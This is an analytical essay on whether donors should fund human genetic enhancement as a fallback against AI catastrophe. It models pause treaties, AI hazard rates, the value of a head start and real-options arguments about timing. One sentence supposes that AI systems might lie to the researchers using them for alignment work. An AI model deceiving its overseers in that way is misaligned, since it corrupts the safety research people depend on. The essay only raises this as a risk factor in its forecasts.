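*AI 2040* describes an outcome called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and each can check what the other is doing. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are better than the best human experts, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the aim of the group behind *AI 2040* as delaying superintelligence until the world is ready for it, since people cannot prevent it altogether.

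*AI 2040* recommends Plan A, but its authors do not expect it to happen. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the individual authors' estimates range from 3% to 15%. The difference may come from how loosely each source defines the plan. Friedman's main objection is that the scenario assumes the political change it depends on. That seems fair, but the low probabilities already allow for it.

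Checking compliance with such a deal might be easier than reaching one. Kokotajlo says that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. One reader of *AI 2040* doubted that limits on data centres would be enough, because researchers might publish a much more efficient training method that works on modest hardware. *AI 2040* does include a plan to slow such discoveries, but keeping an idea from spreading is much harder than counting chips.

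Enhancement would also be unlikely to help under Plan A. If the plan stayed on schedule, superintelligence would arrive in 2040, two years before adult enhancement could arrive at the earliest and twelve years before germline enhancement could. The AI experts of the 2030s would have done the alignment research. Enhanced people would help only if those experts failed and governments extended the pause, which the plan allows them to do indefinitely.

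A deal would be hard to sustain for that long. Friedman reports that the authors put the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. If the two countries signed in 2029 and the risk stayed the same in each later decade, the agreement would have an 11% chance of surviving until 2063, the middle date for germline enhancement. With a 10% chance of signing, the overall probability is about 1%. This may be too low, since an agreement that lasted 20 years might become part of ordinary politics, as some arms treaties have.

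The paper also sketches a longer pause, called Plan S. A reader asked why it left out human enhancement. One author replied that enhancement did not seem as important to him as it did to others, and that it was only one of several ways the world might become better prepared, such as better public reasoning about AI or the invention of reliable lie detectors. He was also reluctant to raise a subject that would offend many people unless he thought it was important. The reader answered that enhancement was exactly what people should use the extra time for.

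Another reader proposed an agreement to destroy a large share of the world's advanced chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. He estimated that if the agreement broke down, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again. Such an agreement would be much better for enhancement. If it began in 2029 and lasted 20 years, and rebuilding and training took another 15, AGI would not arrive until about 2064. One *AI 2040* author thought the proposal might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with perhaps 100,000 chips could get ahead of everyone else. The reader thought spies would probably find such a project.

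AI might slow without any agreement if investors lost enthusiasm. Benson-Tilsen thinks they could well lose some, but he doubts that this would slow research towards AGI very much. He calls work towards a pause a top priority, and in *New cause area* he calls it the main plausible hope if AGI would otherwise come soon.

### Whether enhanced people would make the difference

There is very little evidence about how likely we are to be in a world where enhancement helps. Benson-Tilsen compares working on alignment today to the ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon. If alignment is that short of ideas, having many more exceptional thinkers could help a great deal.

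The comparison also suggests how enhanced people might fail, since a few hundred more geniuses in Athens would not have built a rocket. The harder alignment is, the less likely it is that either AI-assisted research or enhanced people will solve it. A donor who is very pessimistic about AI-assisted research because alignment is so hard should therefore be less confident in enhancement too. There is less reason to doubt enhancement if the pessimism comes from the possibility that AI systems will lie, since enhanced people would not necessarily share that fault.

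Enhanced people could help even if they did not solve alignment. Benson-Tilsen suggests that they might work out how to keep a ban on dangerous AI in force, or develop better methods of enhancement. They might also solve some of the problems that tempt people to build AGI.

One sceptical reader of Benson-Tilsen's thought that expertise might be limited mainly by experience. The reader cited an argument that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, had learned from about as much play as a human champion sees. If expertise depends mostly on practice, enhanced people would save less time than expected. Benson-Tilsen accepts that education matters but doesn't see why that would make enhancement ineffective.

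Whether enhancement helps also depends heavily on how many people are enhanced. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, the reader who wanted enhancement in Plan S imagined raising the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations, while the author had in mind a small group of exceptionally gifted children. He thought the larger change would take at least 40 years even if everything moved extremely quickly, and would still be very unlikely after 60. He seems right about the pace, because many parents would have to choose enhancement, which most people currently consider a misuse of technology. A world in which enhancement helps in the 2060s would therefore have some very gifted researchers but not a generally wiser society.

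The methods may also fail. A co-author of an earlier proposal to edit genes in adult brains wrote in the same discussion that he now considers it far too optimistic. He thinks germline enhancement is quite likely to work within the next couple of decades, but that estimate doesn't include the years the children would need to grow up.

### Odds that supporters have given

Supporters of enhancement have occasionally published odds much higher than 1%. In an older forum discussion, one of them gave his plan to work on genetic enhancement a 20–30% chance of having a major impact on alignment, though he thought even this range might be too optimistic. For the plan to succeed, he said, the technology had to work, enough parents had to use it, the traits they chose had to favour safety over danger, and the children had to grow up before AGI arrived. He reckoned that if the technology took ten years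 and the children needed 30 more to have an influence, the plan would work only if AGI did not arrive before 2062.

In another old discussion, a supporter who was considering a career in genetics was warned that AI would transform the world long before genetic engineering mattered. He accepted that his work would count for little if that happened before 2050, but said that 50% odds of a huge impact were worth taking. His 50% figure seems to have been mainly a judgement about timing.

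Neither supporter's odds account for the chance that AI-assisted alignment would make enhancement unnecessary. Both also wrote before much of the recent progress in AI, so their odds are better treated as past beliefs than as current estimates.

A third forum commenter argued, more usefully, that a two-thirds chance of AGI within 20 years would reduce the value of enhancement by only a factor of three, and that other uncertainties, such as the cost and the probability of success, were much larger. The arithmetic is right if enhanced people are ready in 20 years. If they need 36 years, the value falls by a factor of about seven. A two-thirds chance within 20 years works out at about 5.3% a year, which leaves about a 14% chance of reaching the 36th year without AGI.

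### Three illustrative cases

The table lists time first, then whether AI-assisted alignment has failed. The order does not affect the result as long as each probability is conditional on the rows above it. Each case uses its own germline timeline, with optimistic forecasts paired with the fast timeline and pessimistic forecasts with the slow one. All figures are illustrative.

| | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
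|---|---|---|---|---|
| First useful work | 2079 | 2063 | 2052 | Slow, middle and fast germline timelines |
| AGI has not arrived by then, even without a pause | 0.4% | 7% | 28% | A 10%, 7% or 5% chance of AGI each year |
| AGI would have arrived, but a pause still prevents it | 0.1% | 1% | 7% | A 3%, 10% or 20% chance of a deal, times its chance of lasting |
| **Enough time** | **0.5%** | **8%** | **35%** | Sum of the two rows above |
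| AI-assisted alignment has failed or nobody can use it, given enough time | 20% | 40% | 70% | Assumptions |
| **Hedge world** | **0.1%** | **3%** | **25%** | Product |
| Enhancement works and makes the difference, given a hedge world | 10% | 25% | 50% | Assumptions |
| **Enhancement helps** | **0.01%** | **0.8%** | **12%** | Product |

In the low and middle cases, a deal signed in 2029 has a 48% chance of breaking down each decade. In the high case, half of all deals last until 2052. The chance of failure is below 50% in the middle case because researchers also have longer to make AI assistance work in futures with plenty of time.

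Timing matters far more than anything else in the table. The chance of enough time is 70 times higher in the high case than in the low one, while the chance of failure is only three and a half times higher. A reasonable person could be even more pessimistic than the low case, since Kokotajlo expects AI research to be automated sooner than a 10% yearly chance of AGI would imply.

If adult enhancement were ready in 2042, as in the fast adult timeline, and the yearly chance of AGI were 5%, enhancement would have a 46% chance of arriving before AGI, compared with 28% in the fast germline timeline. But there is less reason to expect a large gain from any adult method, so the last assumption in the table would have to be lower.

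These probabilities could also change quickly. If governments agreed to a pause that everyone expected to last into the 2060s, the chance of having enough time in the middle case would rise from 8% to nearly 100%. The chance of a hedge world would then be about 40%, and the chance that enhancement helps would be about 10%, or possibly higher if the agreement also banned the AI systems that researchers would have used for alignment.

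## What a head start is worth

A donor pays for a head start on enhancement, which matters only if catastrophe would otherwise have come during the years it saves. The donor adds only part of the 0.8% chance that enhancement helps in the middle case, because much of that chance would exist anyway.

Under the middle assumptions, a five-year head start would lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.4 percentage points, or by as little as 0.1 if the research takes enhanced people a long time. The cost of that head start is much harder to estimate.

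### Rescue in year 40 or year 50

Benson-Tilsen's simplest example, in the *FAQ*, supposes that funding allows people to save the world 40 years from now instead of 50. If AGI would have caused a catastrophe in year 20, the funding makes no difference, because both rescues come too late. It also makes no difference if it would have come in year 70, because both rescues come in time. The gain is therefore the probability that the catastrophe would have come between years 40 and 50.

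If the hazard rate is 5% a year, the chance of getting through 40 years is 0.95 multiplied by itself 40 times. The gain is:

0.95^40 − 0.95^50 = 0.129 − 0.077 = 0.052

So the ten years reduce existential risk by about 5 percentage points. At a hazard rate of 10%, the reduction is about 1 point. Benson-Tilsen calls 10% an extremely aggressive assumption, and he argues that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is still very valuable.

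A lower hazard rate makes the head start more valuable only up to a point. Among constant hazard rates, the gain from this head start is greatest at about 2.2%, where it reaches 8.2 points. Below that rate, the gain shrinks because catastrophe becomes less likely to fall in the ten years that the donor saves.

The rule of thumb for such cases in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (Benson-Tilsen, 2022) is to multiply the number of years saved by the probability, as seen from today, that catastrophe comes in any given year around the time of the rescue. At a 5% hazard rate, the chance that catastrophe comes in year 45 is about 0.5%, because it will probably have come earlier. Ten years at 0.5% each again gives 5 percentage points. He summarizes the benefit as between a third and half of a percentage point per year saved.

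### The model of 2022

The full model replaces the fixed date of rescue with a research programme of uncertain length. Once biologists have a working method of enhancement, nothing useful happens for 20 years. The enhanced people then complete ten stages of research in sequence, each taking two years on average. The whole process takes 40 years on average, though it could easily take five years more or less.

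Call the hazard rate λ and the time from the method's creation to a solution L. Suppose that the method is ready in s1 years with the donor's help and in s2 years without it. The solution then comes in year s1 + L or year s2 + L, and the gain is the chance that catastrophe falls between those two dates. With a constant hazard rate, the chance of getting through t years is exp(−λt), so for any given L the gain is:

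exp(−λ(s1 + L)) − exp(−λ(s2 + L))

Averaging over the possible values of L, which mathematicians write as E[ ], gives:

gain = E[exp(−λL)] × (exp(−λs1) − exp(−λs2))

The first factor is the chance of avoiding catastrophe during the wait and the research, once the method exists. The second is the chance that catastrophe happens between the earlier and later dates on which the method could be ready. For Benson-Tilsen's programme, the first factor is exp(−20λ) / (1 + 2λ)^10. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% each year, λ is 0.0513 and the first factor is 0.358 × 0.377, or 0.135. If the method is ready in 10 years instead of 15, the second factor is 0.599 − 0.463, also about 0.135. Their product is 0.018.

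The table gives the gain in percentage points. Benson-Tilsen published the 5% column and the 3.1 in the next column, and the other values come from the same formula.

| Method ready in | Instead of | 5% hazard | 3% hazard | 10% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 years | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| 5 years | 15 years | 4.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| 10 years | 15 years | 1.8 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | 20 years | 3.2 | 5.8 | 0.4 |

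He prints the first figure as 0.023, but the formula gives 0.0236, which rounds to 2.4 points.

The third row fits the middle germline timeline best. Research and testing take 15 years in that timeline, and the first children are old enough to work 21 years later. A donor who saved five of the 15 years would gain 1.8 points at a 5% hazard rate, if everything else in the model were right.

### What the model takes for granted

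Benson-Tilsen assumes that catastrophe is certain unless enhanced people prevent it. He says this simplifies the analysis, and that anyone using the results should scale them down by the chance that something else prevents the catastrophe. The correction is large for someone who thinks AI-assisted alignment will probably work, and small for someone who agrees with Yudkowsky.

Benson-Tilsen also assumes that enhanced people always succeed in the end. In the model, they have a 93% chance of solving alignment within 50 years of the method's creation. He concedes that this is arguably optimistic, though he doesn't think it is crazy. He says the results need scaling down to account for the chance that enhanced people never succeed.

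How long the research takes matters almost as much as whether it succeeds. The gain from having the method in 10 years instead of 15 is 1.8 points if each stage takes two years, 0.8 if each takes four, and 4.9 if the enhanced people solve the problem as soon as they start work. In the model, ten stages in a row take as long for a thousand researchers as for ten. That may be roughly right for a problem that needs a series of deep insights, but it overestimates the time needed if different groups can work on different parts at once.

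Another assumption is that the timing of AGI is unrelated to progress in enhancement. This could be wrong if, for example, rapid progress in AI also speeds up biology, so that the laboratory work a donor funds saves little time. But in that case AGI would probably arrive before any enhanced child had grown up, so the head start would have been worthless anyway. The relevant figure is therefore the number of years the money would save if AI progress is slow, which is probably larger than the average over all futures.

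### If most of the risk comes early

Many people who work on AI risk expect the next 15 years to be much more dangerous than the years after. In the 2022 model, no solution can arrive until 20 years after the method exists, so the head start could not prevent any catastrophe before 2040. To account for an early peak in risk, we only need to calculate the gain assuming no catastrophe happens before 2040, then multiply it by the probability that none does.

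The table does this for a method ready in 2037 instead of 2042. The last four rows illustrate an early peak.

| When catastrophe comes | Chance it comes before 2040 | Gain from five years, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely in each of the next 100 years | 13% | 5.0 |
| 3% hazard throughout | 33% | 3.1 |
| 5% hazard throughout | 49% | 1.8 |
| 10% hazard throughout | 75% | 0.3 |
| Early peak, then 2% hazard | 80% | 0.9 |
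| Early peak, then 5% hazard | 80% | 0.7 |
| Early peak, then 10% hazard | 80% | 0.2 |
| Very high early peak, then 2% hazard | 95% | 0.2 |

Benson-Tilsen uses the first row as an example too, but calls it implausible.

Moving most of the risk before 2040 cuts the gain from a head start by about half or more compared with a steady 5% annual risk, but does not always eliminate it. Someone who expects an 80% chance of catastrophe before 2040 and a 2% annual risk afterwards should value the head start more than three times as highly as someone who expects 10% every year, even though the second person thinks catastrophe before 2040 is slightly less likely. The gain depends on how much probability is left for the 2070s and 2080s, when the enhanced people would be finishing their work.

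The hazard rate could quite plausibly fall after 2040, because if AGI hasn't arrived by then, that would be a reason to lower it.

Uncertainty about the hazard rate also strengthens the case for enhancement. Suppose a donor thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 3% or 10%. Averaging the gains at the two rates gives 1.7 points, while calculating the gain at the average rate of 6.5% gives only 1.1. Averaging the gains is correct because most of the head start's benefit comes in futures where the hazard rate is low.

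In the last row of the table, a five-year head start is worth 0.2 points to someone who is 95% sure of catastrophe before 2040. Allowing for the chance that enhancement fails or that nobody needs it would lower that figure further. This part of the argument therefore seems to support a much weaker conclusion for people who are fairly confident that AGI will come soon, although one reader who recommended the *FAQ*, and who expected AGI sooner than Benson-Tilsen does, thought it should persuade even them.

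### Allowing for failure and for success elsewhere

The previous section's three cases already include guesses for both of those chances, so the simplest approach is to move the date forward by five years in each case and see how much the probability that enhancement helps goes up. The calculation is illustrative, like the cases.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First useful work, without the head start | 2079 | 2063 | 2052 |
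| First useful work, with it | 2074 | 2058 | 2047 |
| Enough time | 0.5% → 0.9% | 8% → 12% | 35% → 43% |
| Enhancement helps | 0.011% → 0.017% | 0.8% → 1.2% | 12% → 15% |
| **Gain, in percentage points** | **0.007** | **0.4** | **2.9** |

In the middle case, a five-year head start raises the chance that enhancement helps by 0.4 percentage points, so it prevents a catastrophe in about one future out of 250. This is an increase of almost half, but from a low starting point.

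The high case is even more optimistic than it looks. Research and testing take only nine years in the fast germline timeline, so a donor would have to cut that time by more than half to gain five years.

These figures may still be too high. The table counts a future as having enough time if enhanced people start work before AGI arrives, while the 2022 model requires them to finish before then. At the middle case's 7% hazard rate, the 2022 model gives a gain of 0.9 points. Multiplying this by the middle case's 40% chance that AI-assisted alignment has failed and 25% chance that enhancement makes the difference leaves 0.09 points. That is probably too low, because the 25% was already meant to allow for some enhanced people running out of time. On these assumptions, the answer is therefore somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4 points.

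Benson-Tilsen says in the *FAQ* that a ten-year head start lowers existential risk by "a few percentage points" unless someone is very confident that AGI will come soon. This is correct within his model, but after the corrections he recommends, only someone close to the high case would estimate that ten years lowers the risk by that much.

### A year sooner or a year more of pause

In card games, an "out" is a card that could still win a losing player the hand. Benson-Tilsen argues in the *FAQ* that if humanity has only one long-term out, bringing it forward by a year is worth exactly as much as extending a pause by a year.

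Enhanced people succeed if they finish their AI safety work before AGI arrives. If they would finish in 2080 and AGI would arrive in 2079, they would be a year too late. Finishing a year sooner would close that gap, and so would delaying AGI by a year.

A year's head start on enhancement is worth as much as a year of pause only if nothing else could make AI safe. A pause would also help ordinary alignment researchers, diplomats and anyone else working on the problem, so a year of it should be worth more to anyone who thinks those people might succeed. But a campaign for a pause may achieve nothing, so a donor should compare a year of head start with the number of years the same money would add to a pause on average, including the campaigns that fail.

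Averages can mislead here, because a ten-year pause may be worth more than ten times as much as a one-year pause. With a rescue due in year 50 and a 5% annual hazard rate, a one-year pause would raise the chance of rescue by 0.4 percentage points, a ten-year pause by 5.2 and a 20-year pause by 13.8. A 10% chance of a ten-year pause is therefore worth slightly more than a guaranteed one-year pause.

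Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher who writes about AI risk, has argued for a similar conclusion on broader grounds. He thinks each extra year of a pause could be worth more than the one before, partly because enhanced people would begin to arrive during a long pause, and each generation of them could greatly speed up work on the remaining problems. He also argues that humanity might eventually understand the situation well enough to make good decisions about AI from then on, so the last years before that point would be extremely valuable.

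His remaining reason is that several problems may all need solving before the future can go well. He gives an example in which the chance of solving one problem is 50% with no pause, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after 20. The first decade adds 25 percentage points and the second only 12.5. But if there are four such problems, and failing at any one of them is fatal, the chance of solving them all goes from 6% to 32% to 59%. The second decade then adds slightly more than the first, but the third adds only 19 points, so returns eventually diminish even in this example.

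The philosopher William MacAskill, who was debating Dai, instead expects the early part of a slowdown to be the most valuable, as early work is in most research. He suggests that stretching an AI takeoff from six months to a year would do at least as much good as stretching one from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier. He also points out that the benefit can't grow indefinitely, because once people have solved a problem there is nothing more to gain.

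The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, likewise expects the benefits to come early. He supposes that safety work would go very fast for a few weeks or months once researchers had a real AGI to study, fairly fast for about another year, and more slowly for several years after that, until only very slow fundamental research was left. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts months or a few years, which would be too short for enhancement to help.

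That conclusion depends on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people who are already alive, and he assumes that aligned superintelligence could raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. Each year of waiting would therefore deprive many people of a very long life. A donor who cares mainly about future generations would accept a much longer pause for a small reduction in risk. Bostrom himself says that a 50-year wait might make sense if medicine were about to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%. Fifty years would be long enough for enhanced people to arrive on the middle germline timeline.

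MacAskill and Bostrom may well be right about the first few years of a pause, and Dai about the later ones. Ordinary researchers would solve the easier problems first and then slow down. If enhanced people arrived 30 or 40 years later, progress could speed up again. A ten-year pause would get most of the early benefit but end before enhanced people could help, so extending it by five years might achieve very little.

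A head start would shorten the pause that enhancement needs. With the breakdown risk assumed earlier, a treaty signed in 2029 has a 15% chance of lasting until 2058 and an 11% chance of lasting until 2063. A five-year head start is most valuable when a pause could last for decades but might also break down. It would matter much less if everyone expected the treaty to last for a century, because enhanced people would have plenty of time either way.

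### How many years the money buys

Benson-Tilsen acknowledged in 2022 that some readers might not think it plausible to speed up enhancement by five or ten years. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many years a given sum would save, and the existing evidence is indirect.

Benson-Tilsen admits in *Projects that might help accelerate strong reprogenetics* that outsiders will generally find it hard to accelerate the field, because it mostly consists of sciences that already receive significant resources, such as stem cell biology, gene editing and DNA sequencing. The progress already under way makes him confident that germline enhancement will work, but it also means that an extra donor would bring the date forward less.

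He is more hopeful in *New cause area*, where he says that several areas, mainly in germline enhancement, could go faster with much more funding. He bases this on his own technical roadmaps, and notes that they have not been peer-reviewed and that he is not a trained biologist. In an appeal for donations, the Berkeley Genomics Project argues that the many technical and social problems to work on suggest "some tractability". That is a reason to expect money to help, but we cannot tell from it whether a few million dollars would save a month or a year.

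Benson-Tilsen also relies on how few people work on speeding up enhancement. He asks in the *FAQ* whether someone would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working on this. The comparison favours enhancement less than it seems to, because far more than two people work on the relevant biology. Laboratories that make human eggs to treat infertility do much of the work that enhancement needs. The third person would have an unusually large effect only on tasks that those laboratories neglect, such as combining the techniques for repeated selection.

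One reader doubted that AI safety donors affected the pace of germline enhancement, since the real obstacles were legal bans, social stigma and governments' lack of interest. Benson-Tilsen replied that he had spoken to dozens of people who gave the early arrival of AGI as a main reason for thinking that germline enhancement wouldn't help. He may be right that these beliefs keep people and money away. But if the law is the slowest step, better-funded laboratories would finish earlier and then wait for the law to change.

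The choice of project therefore matters a great deal. *SFF's HSEE grant round* lists interests ranging from ethics and advocacy to brain interfaces and chromosome engineering. Funding brain interfaces could bring adult enhancement forward, but it would not make germline enhancement arrive any sooner.

A donor can roughly estimate a grant's value by discounting the time it saves on one step. Suppose a grant lets biologists learn to mature human eggs four years sooner. If there is a 50% chance that this step was holding up all the others, and a 50% chance that nobody else would have paid for the same work, the expected head start is one year. In the middle case, a one-year head start reduces risk by about 0.06 percentage points. To take two arbitrary costs, the donor would pay about $800 million per percentage point if the grant cost $50 million, and about $8 billion if it cost $500 million.

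The years saved are easiest to estimate for safety tests that nobody can hurry. If a donor pays for a group of monkeys two years before anyone else would have, the results should arrive two years sooner. But the head start will be shorter if biologists change the technique and have to repeat the test, or if the human method isn't ready when the results come in.

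## Whether to start now or wait for more information

A donor who waits ten years will probably know much more about whether AI-assisted alignment works. In the example below, waiting saves an expected $350 million but raises the risk of catastrophe by about 0.9 percentage points. A programme with a fifth of the budget would secure almost half the benefit and risk far less money. Starting small therefore looks better than waiting, and better value than funding everything at once, provided that a small programme can save several years.

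### Two options, one budget

In finance, an option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. Real-options theory applies the same idea to investments such as factories. A company that can build a factory either this year or next can wait to see next year's prices and drop the plan if they are bad, but it loses that choice once it builds. Option value is the extra value of being able to decide later, with more information.

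A donor with $50 million can wait to see whether AI-assisted alignment turns out well and, if it does, spend the money on something else. Funding enhancement today gives up that option, because money spent on salaries can't be recovered.

If enhancement were ready to use, humanity would have a different option, a fallback in case AI-assisted alignment failed. Enhancement can't be developed at short notice, so work on it would have to start before any such failure.

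Uncertainty about AI makes both starting now and waiting more valuable, so it is not by itself a reason to wait. A donor who was sure that AI-assisted alignment would work would need no fallback, and one who was sure it would fail would have no reason to wait.

Even with a method for germline enhancement ready, the first children would take about two decades to grow up. The wait would be shorter if parents had already started using the method for their own reasons.

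### Why economists usually advise waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a natural area that a developer could build on now or later but could not restore afterward. They showed that if better information is on the way, losing the option to preserve the area is a reason against building now, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk.

*The Value of Waiting to Invest*, a 1982 paper by McDonald and Siegel, quantified the same idea for companies. It found that a company that invests as soon as the benefits exceed the costs will often invest too early. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, it may do best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs. The usual reference for this approach is Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*.

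*Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) gives an example of why waiting can be worthwhile. A project costs $3 today and will certainly pay $3.20. Next year the cost will either fall to $2 or rise to $4, with equal probability. Investing today earns 20 cents. A company that waits will invest only if the cost falls, so it has a 50% chance of earning $1.20, or 60 cents on average. It should wait, even though the project is already profitable.

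Much of this applies to a donor considering enhancement. The donor can't recover money once it is spent, can postpone the decision, and will learn how AI is going without funding any biology research. But Pindyck's project still pays $3.20 if the company starts a year late, while a late start on enhancement may achieve nothing because catastrophe may come first.

### Projects that take years to finish

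The standard model also assumes that a project begins to pay as soon as the investor spends the money. *Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build* (Marmer and Slade, 2018) explains that the advice can change if there is a delay. It draws on a 1996 model by Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange, in which a company waits years for a finished project. If the company puts off investing and prices then rise, it can't benefit from them because it has nothing built. If it has already started and prices fall, it can limit its loss by abandoning the project.

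Suppose a finished mine is equally likely to be worth $8 million or $12 million, for an average of $10 million. If the equally likely outcomes are instead a $30 million gain and a $10 million loss, the average is the same, but the owner would abandon the loss-making mine, so having the mine ready is worth $15 million. Because the owner can walk away, greater uncertainty makes it more valuable to have started.

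Bar-Ilan and Strange's result holds only if construction takes a long time and the company commits the money at the start and can abandon the project on completion. Even then, greater uncertainty can either speed up or delay investment, because it also makes waiting more valuable.

Saman Majd and Pindyck had reached the opposite conclusion in 1987. In their model, a company also needs years to build because it can spend only so much each year, but it can change its plans at no cost as news arrives. A long construction time then makes uncertainty an even stronger reason to delay spending.

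Marmer and Slade tested this on American copper mines that opened between 1835 and 1986. Mines suit Bar-Ilan and Strange's conditions well, because they take years to build and owners can postpone the opening if the price of copper collapses, as several in Chile did in 2013. Greater uncertainty about the price encouraged companies to open mines, and for many mines it lowered the price at which they were willing to begin. The study covers only one industry, and the long period made it necessary to use imperfect measures. Most studies of companies' overall investment find that uncertainty discourages it. This doesn't surprise Marmer and Slade, because adding equipment bit by bit is a different decision from opening a mine.

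The effect of uncertainty on when to invest depends on the delay between starting a project and finishing it. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) simulated an electricity company facing unpredictable demand. When a power station took one year to build, greater uncertainty made the company wait. When it took eight years, uncertainty had much less effect and sometimes made the company build slightly earlier. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) found that when the delay is long enough, some extra uncertainty speeds up investment, but a great deal of it slows investment down again. According to *Implementation lag and the investment decision* (Sarkar and Zhang, 2013), a longer delay normally makes investors demand more before they invest, unless they can largely reverse the project or its payoff is growing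 fast.

The benefit of enhancement is more likely to shrink than grow over time. At a 4% hazard rate, the chance that enhanced people will be ready in time falls by 4% for each year of delay. That is a reason not to wait, but it may also be a reason never to start, if the benefit will be too small by the time it arrives.

Nobody really knows the hazard rate, either. Economists call unknown odds Knightian uncertainty. Delaney (2022), in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, studied an investor who dislikes this uncertainty and plans for the worst plausible odds. If the investment pays off immediately, this investor acts sooner than usual to take a fixed payoff and end the uncertainty. With a long enough delay before the payoff, the investor acts later, because the uncertainty continues after the money is spent. A very cautious donor might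 therefore hold back from funding enhancement. But that donor should also assume the worst about AI-assisted alignment, which makes enhancement more attractive as a fallback.

Jeon and Nishihara describe a proof that uncertainty about construction time always speeds up investment, and they show how to convert an uncertain construction time into an equivalent certain one. Uncertainty has a similar effect on enhancement. Suppose the project will take either 20 or 40 years, with equal probability. At a 4% hazard rate, the average chance of finishing before a catastrophe is 32%, the same as for a project that certainly takes 28 years. This is less than the 30-year average because finishing ten years early raises the chance of success by more than finishing ten years late lowers it.

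Enhancement would take far longer than building a copper mine or a power station, and a donor could abandon it at any point, as Bar-Ilan and Strange's model requires. But the donor doesn't have to commit all the money at the start, which makes the position more like the one Majd and Pindyck described. These models therefore can't settle whether a donor should start now or wait, but they give good reason not to apply the rule about waiting until benefits are twice the costs to a project that takes 30 years.

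### Finding out by doing the work

In Pindyck's example, the company learned next year's cost by waiting. Other facts can be learned only by doing the work, and he concludes that uncertainty about these is a reason to start rather than wait.

Suppose the first phase of a company's project costs $1. There is a 50% chance that the first phase will finish the project, and a 50% chance that it will need a second phase costing $4. The finished project is worth $2.80. Committing to finish it would be a bad investment, because the expected cost is $3. But the company can pay for the first phase and stop if the project needs the second. It then spends $1 for a 50% chance of $2.80, an average gain of 40 cents. Waiting would be pointless, because the company would know no more next year than it does today.

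Pindyck calls this technical uncertainty, and he contrasts it with changes in prices or regulations, which happen whether or not the company is building. He calculated the highest expected cost at which a company should begin a project worth $10 million, if it can spend at most $2 million a year and the interest rate is 5%. With no uncertainty, the limit is $8.9 million. It rises to $13.8 million if technical uncertainty makes the standard deviation of the total cost as large as the expected cost, and falls to $4.9 million if outside changes move the cost by about 20% in a typical year. With both kinds of uncertainty, the limit is $7.6 million, so moderate outside uncertainty can outweigh large technical uncertainty.

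Pindyck applied the method to American nuclear power stations at the end of 1982. A kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000 and cost an expected $1,435 to build. If the only uncertainty had been technical, building would have been justified at an expected cost of up to $1,881. But regulations were also changing unpredictably, and on his highest estimate of that uncertainty the limit was below $900. On that estimate, companies were right to stop work even on some stations that were 40% complete.

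Germline enhancement involves both kinds of uncertainty. Biologists can only find out whether they can grow a healthy human egg by trying, which favours starting now. Donors have little control over whether governments will permit germline enhancement or whether AI-assisted alignment will work. The legal uncertainty is especially similar to the nuclear case, and is a good reason not to build expensive clinics or large production facilities yet.

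A donor may also be able to learn about the biology without paying for it. A donor who pays for the same experiments as companies such as Conception would soon have learned most of the results anyway. Pindyck's argument for starting assumes that nobody else is doing the same work, so it applies mainly to work that those companies neglect.

### A worked example

The following example puts the cost of waiting beside the cost of starting too soon. All of its figures are illustrative.

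Suppose that AI-assisted alignment has a 30% chance of failing, and that in ten years everyone will know whether it has. Enhancement takes 30 years. In futures where AI-assisted alignment fails, the hazard rate for catastrophe is 4% a year, starting today, and enhanced people have a 30% chance of preventing catastrophe if they arrive in time. A full programme costs $50 million a year.

A donor who starts now has enhanced people in year 30. One who waits for the answer has them in year 40. Starting now therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe by:

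0.3 × 0.3 × (0.96^30 − 0.96^40) = 0.09 × (0.294 − 0.195) ≈ 0.009

This is about 0.9 percentage points of risk. The donor will have spent $500 million by year 10, and there is a 70% chance that AI-assisted alignment will have worked by then and the spending was useless as insurance. The expected waste is $350 million, or roughly $400 million per percentage point.

Waiting is better if spending $350 million on other safety work would lower the risk by more than 0.9 points. The high chance that the money is wasted does not by itself justify waiting, because most insurance pays out less than 30% of the time.

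Suppose a programme costing $10 million a year would buy half of the head start, so that enhanced people arrive in year 35. The risk falls by about 0.4 points and the expected waste is $70 million, or about $175 million per point. Moving from this small programme to the full one lowers the risk by another 0.5 points for another $280 million, so the extra money reduces risk less per dollar than the first $10 million a year.

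This depends heavily on the assumption that a fifth of the money saves half as much time. If the small programme saved only 2.4 years instead of five, it would be no better value than the full one. A small programme seems most likely to do well if it pays for cheap, slow work that would otherwise hold everything up later, such as following monkeys born from laboratory-made eggs.

The next table varies the date when people learn whether AI-assisted alignment has failed. The small programme saves half the waiting time in every case.

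| Failure becomes known in | Full programme: fall in risk | Full programme: expected waste | Small programme: fall in risk | Small programme: expected waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 0.2 points | $70 million | 0.1 points | $14 million |
| Year 5 | 0.5 points | $175 million | 0.2 points | $35 million |
| Year 10 | 0.9 points | $350 million | 0.4 points | $70 million |
| Year 20 | 1.5 points | $700 million | 0.6 points | $140 million |

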